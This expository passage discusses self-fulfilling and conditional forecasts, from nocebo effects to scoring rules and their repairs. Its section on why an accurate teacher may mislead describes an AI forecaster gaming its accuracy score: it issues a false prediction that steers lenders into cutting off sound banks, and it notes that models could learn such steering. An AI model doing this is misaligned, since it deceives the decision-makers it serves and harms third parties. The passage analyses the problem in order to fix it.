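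A forecast conditional on an action can also affect the outcome by changing what people expect. *Translating knowledge on placebo and nocebo effects into clinical practice* describes a study of men taking finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates and hair loss. Of the men who had heard that it might cause sexual problems, 43.6% reported them, compared with 15.3% of those who hadn't. For atenolol, a drug for high blood pressure and heart disease, the figures in another study were 31% and 16%. The patients in each study took the same drug, so a prediction conditional only on taking it would leave out the effect of what they had heard.

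Doctors could also make the prediction depend on the warning, predicting side effects in about 44% of men who are warned about them when they take finasteride and 15% of men who aren't. This would help a doctor decide what to say, but not a patient, who can't read the lower figure without also being warned.

These figures describe what patients reported, which may differ from what the drug did to their bodies. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a review of experiments on harm caused by expecting harm, found that warnings about treatments mainly affected which symptoms people reported or blamed on the treatment. So a drug's measurable effects could stay the same whatever the forecast, even when patients' accounts of them change.

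The list of actions may also be too coarse. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a professor who asks for predictions about lunch at each nearby restaurant. If the forecaster predicts a disappointing meal at one, the professor may still go there but order something cheap and not enjoy it. The prediction was conditional on the restaurant, but it changed the choice of dish. "Lenders keep lending" is too coarse in the same way, since it could mean a five-year loan or an overnight one, and a bank may survive with the first but not the second.

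### Predictions for actions that nobody takes

Even if the conditions cover everything, people can check only the predictions for actions they take. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional prediction *observationally correct* if it is right for every action that has some chance of being taken after people hear it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the actions that have no chance. The prediction itself helps determine which actions are in each group.

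This brings the original problem back in another form. Suppose an AI teaches lenders that flagged banks have a 30% chance of failure without credit and a 90% chance with it. In world A, the first figure is right, but the second should be 5%. The second figure is so high that no lender will lend to a flagged bank, so it is never tested. The lesson is observationally correct, and as in a self-confirming equilibrium, nothing that happens will contradict the wrong figure.

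Lenders could find the mistake by continuing to lend to a few flagged banks chosen at random. The smaller the share they choose, the longer they take to learn whether the prediction was wrong. If they keep lending to one flagged bank in 100, they need 5,000 flagged banks to observe 50 that still receive credit.

With enough such exceptions, retraining becomes much more useful. Boeken and colleagues prove that if every action keeps some chance of being taken and the outcome is forecast-invariant, one round of retraining produces a conditional prediction that is both correct and performatively stable. The proof assumes that the model can express the true probabilities, and in practice retraining also needs enough data to estimate them. In world A, where retraining a plain forecast changes nothing, retraining a conditional one would bring the figure for banks with credit down to 5%.

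### Testing the steps in between

When an action is too dangerous to try even occasionally, researchers can test the steps through which the concept is supposed to work. Suppose the AI explains that the pattern marks banks whose borrowers are likely to default. Losses from those defaults would eventually leave the bank unable to pay its own debts. Whether borrowers miss payments depends mainly on their own finances, so analysts can compare missed payments at flagged and unflagged banks even if no one lends to the flagged banks. If the explanation is right, as it might be in world B, flagged banks should have more missed payments. In world A, both groups should have about the same number.

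The comparison could still mislead, because a bank that has lost its credit may demand early repayment and push its borrowers into default. Payments missed before lenders reacted are therefore better evidence. And a difference would support only the first step, because flagged banks might have worse borrowers and still survive comfortably if lenders did not react.

The choice of step matters because belief may affect some steps and not others. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses* (Vogel, Barthel and colleagues, 2026), 76 healthy people received invented results from a genetic test. One group was told that they were probably very susceptible to stress, which supposedly meant that they released more stress hormones and their hearts sped up more under pressure. A second group received a low-risk result for stress, and a third received the same result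 along with bad news about diabetes. Everyone then had to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of a panel.

The first group felt more restless than the others, but the groups didn't differ significantly in cortisol (a stress hormone), heart rate or blood pressure. The invented result had partly come true in how people felt, but not in the hormones and heart rates it was about. A researcher who only asked participants how they felt might have concluded that the genetic test worked.

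With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small physical effect. Belief did seem to affect the body in an earlier experiment, *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2019), in which researchers randomly told people that they had a high-risk or a protective gene for obesity. According to Vogel and colleagues, the participants' bodies responded in line with what they had been told, for example during exercise, and in some cases this effect was larger than that of the real gene. Belief may therefore affect a physical measurement, so researchers need evidence about the particular step, which sham results like these can provide.

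### Why an accurate teacher may mislead

An AI may also give misleading predictions because they earn a better score. When people use conditional predictions to choose an action, the simplest approach is to score only the prediction for the action they chose, because the others can't be checked. The AI can then improve its score by influencing which action people choose.

Suppose 99% of the flagged banks would fail without credit and 5% would fail with it. Lenders cut off any bank whose predicted risk of failing with credit is 10% or more. An honest teacher predicts 5% with credit and 99% without. Lenders keep lending, and the average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A dishonest teacher predicts 50% with credit and 99% without. Lenders stop lending, 99% of the banks fail as predicted, and the error falls to 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The dishonest teacher gets a better score by offering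 a concept that causes sound banks to fail, and because none of the flagged banks keeps its credit, no outcome can show that the 50% prediction was false.

Here the teacher steers the outcome by influencing which action people choose, and the accuracy score favours the action that makes the outcome easiest to predict. If only 30% of banks failed without credit, as in the original world A, the error after cutting them off would be 0.21, and the teacher would score better by telling the truth. An accuracy score encourages a self-fulfilling concept only when the concept makes events more predictable.

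Experts who are paid for improving an existing forecast have another reason to mislead. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert knows that the figure for wind is right but that solar's real chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind, the better investment, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no improvement. But if the expert corrects the figure for solar and falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

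An AI could learn to behave like this even if its developers never intended to reward influence. Hudson describes several ways this could happen. A model might compare possible predictions and pick the one it expects to score best. Developers or customers might repeatedly keep the systems with the best records, including systems that got them by influencing people. Or a model trained only on historical data, which it couldn't affect, might still pursue a good score once it is in use and can affect the outcome.

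### What scoring rules cannot do

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that the problem extends beyond squared error. They proved that if a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best according to one forecaster, no symmetric scoring rule can reliably lead the forecaster to reveal which action is really best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the person paying for the forecast doesn't have to say which outcomes are good. In their standard example, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. The forecaster does better by claiming that the first succeeds only 20% of the time, because the decision-maker then takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict.

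That forecaster lies only about the action nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know nothing about how people respond to forecasts, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honesty about the action people do take either. Suppose an outcome has a 50% chance under one action and a 10% chance under another, and people take the second only if the forecaster says the outcome has exactly a 20% chance under it. If the forecaster is honest, people take the first action, and the average squared error is 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% gets people to take the second action and has an average error of 0.10, made up of 0.01 for being wrong and 0.09 for the remaining unpredictability. The example is artificial, but one such case is enough to prove the theorem, which holds even if people always have some chance of taking each action.

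For plain forecasts of yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast close to an honest one. These rules are hard to use because getting very close requires enormous differences in stakes, and they prove that this is true of any rule with the same guarantee. A human expert might have to stand to lose millions of dollars for a mistake near a probability of two-thirds, but only a few cents for the same mistake near one half. Such rules also give the forecaster a preference among honest forecasts. If 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if announced, one of the two extremes scores best.

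They also consider training methods in which the forecaster adjusts to outcomes without being rewarded for changing them. Examples include repeated retraining and prediction markets in which no trader has much influence. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts end up at or near a fixed point, but the forecaster doesn't choose the fixed point that is easiest to predict.

### Proposed repairs

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability from the score. The person paying can estimate from the outcomes how much of the squared error comes from the event's unpredictability, and subtract that part. In the earlier example, an agency got a better score by publishing 1 than by publishing the honest 0.6. After the subtraction, 0.6 has an error of zero and 1 has an error of 0.04.

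This repair doesn't require the outcome to be forecast-invariant, as long as some correct prediction exists. But it needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action taken after the same forecast, so it wouldn't work for a single election. It also doesn't test predictions for actions that nobody takes. In world A, for example, a teacher who predicts 30% for banks without credit gets a perfect score whatever the teacher predicts for banks with credit.

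Chen and colleagues deal with those predictions by giving every action some chance of being taken. They then divide each score by the probability of the action that was taken. Suppose lenders commit to lending to one flagged bank in 20 at random, whatever the teacher predicts. Outcomes for those banks count 20 times to make up for their rarity. In the example where losing credit is almost always fatal, the honest teacher's weighted error is 0.0475 + 0.0099, or about 0.06. For the teacher that predicts 50%, it is about 0.26. Chen and colleagues compare the method to an overworked teaching assistant who marks one random question on each exam. Students have to prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked carry more weight.

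The drawback is that decision-makers must sometimes take an action they believe is worse, perhaps the worst available. Hudson doubts that people can credibly commit to this when the action is bad enough, and points out that they may not know the exact probabilities they are dividing by. The method also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that the method isn't available when an AI has a stake in the decision.

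Another approach is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that this gives the forecaster a reason to lead the decision-maker to the best action. But the forecaster earns just as much for any inaccurate prediction that leads to the same action. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. Suppose a regulator values a bank's survival at 1 and its failure at 0. In world A, lending is worth 0.95 on average and cutting off credit 0.70. A bonus of at most 0.2 can't make up for the 0.25 lost by cutting off credit, so the forecaster has no reason to push lenders towards it.

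To set the bonus, the regulator has to know roughly how much the actions differ, which is part of what the forecast was supposed to reveal. The regulator must also put a value on every outcome that matters, and it matters whose values are used. If lenders set the payments according to their own losses, a teacher could be paid well for advising them to abandon banks that would have survived with their help.

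Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete. Each receives their own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. Forecasters then gain nothing by steering people towards a predictable action, because doing so raises everyone's score equally. In the simplest version, the decision-maker believes the most favourable prediction for each action and chooses accordingly. Suppose both forecasters claim that an action with a 50% chance of success has only a 20% chance. Either could tell the truth, get the action chosen and beat the other by 0.09 (0.3²) in squared error. If both exaggerate the prospects of a bad action, either can gain by being honest about it. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that solves Othman and Sandholm's problem must have this competitive form, so developers are unlikely to choose such a rule by accident.

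Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary training, forecasters were very accurate about the chosen action but increasingly inaccurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competitive training, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision-maker did better. When the two competing predictions differed slightly, competitive training also removed steering that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training that only stopped rewarding the steering.

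The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The simulation generated competing predictions by switching off random parts of a single model, so they differed only modestly. Two AI teachers that had learned the same empty pattern from similar data might sincerely agree that flagged banks will fail even with credit. Lenders would then cut those banks off, and neither teacher would know enough to gain by contradicting the other. Competition can give a teacher a reason to reveal what it knows about an untried action, but someone still has to find out what the action would do.
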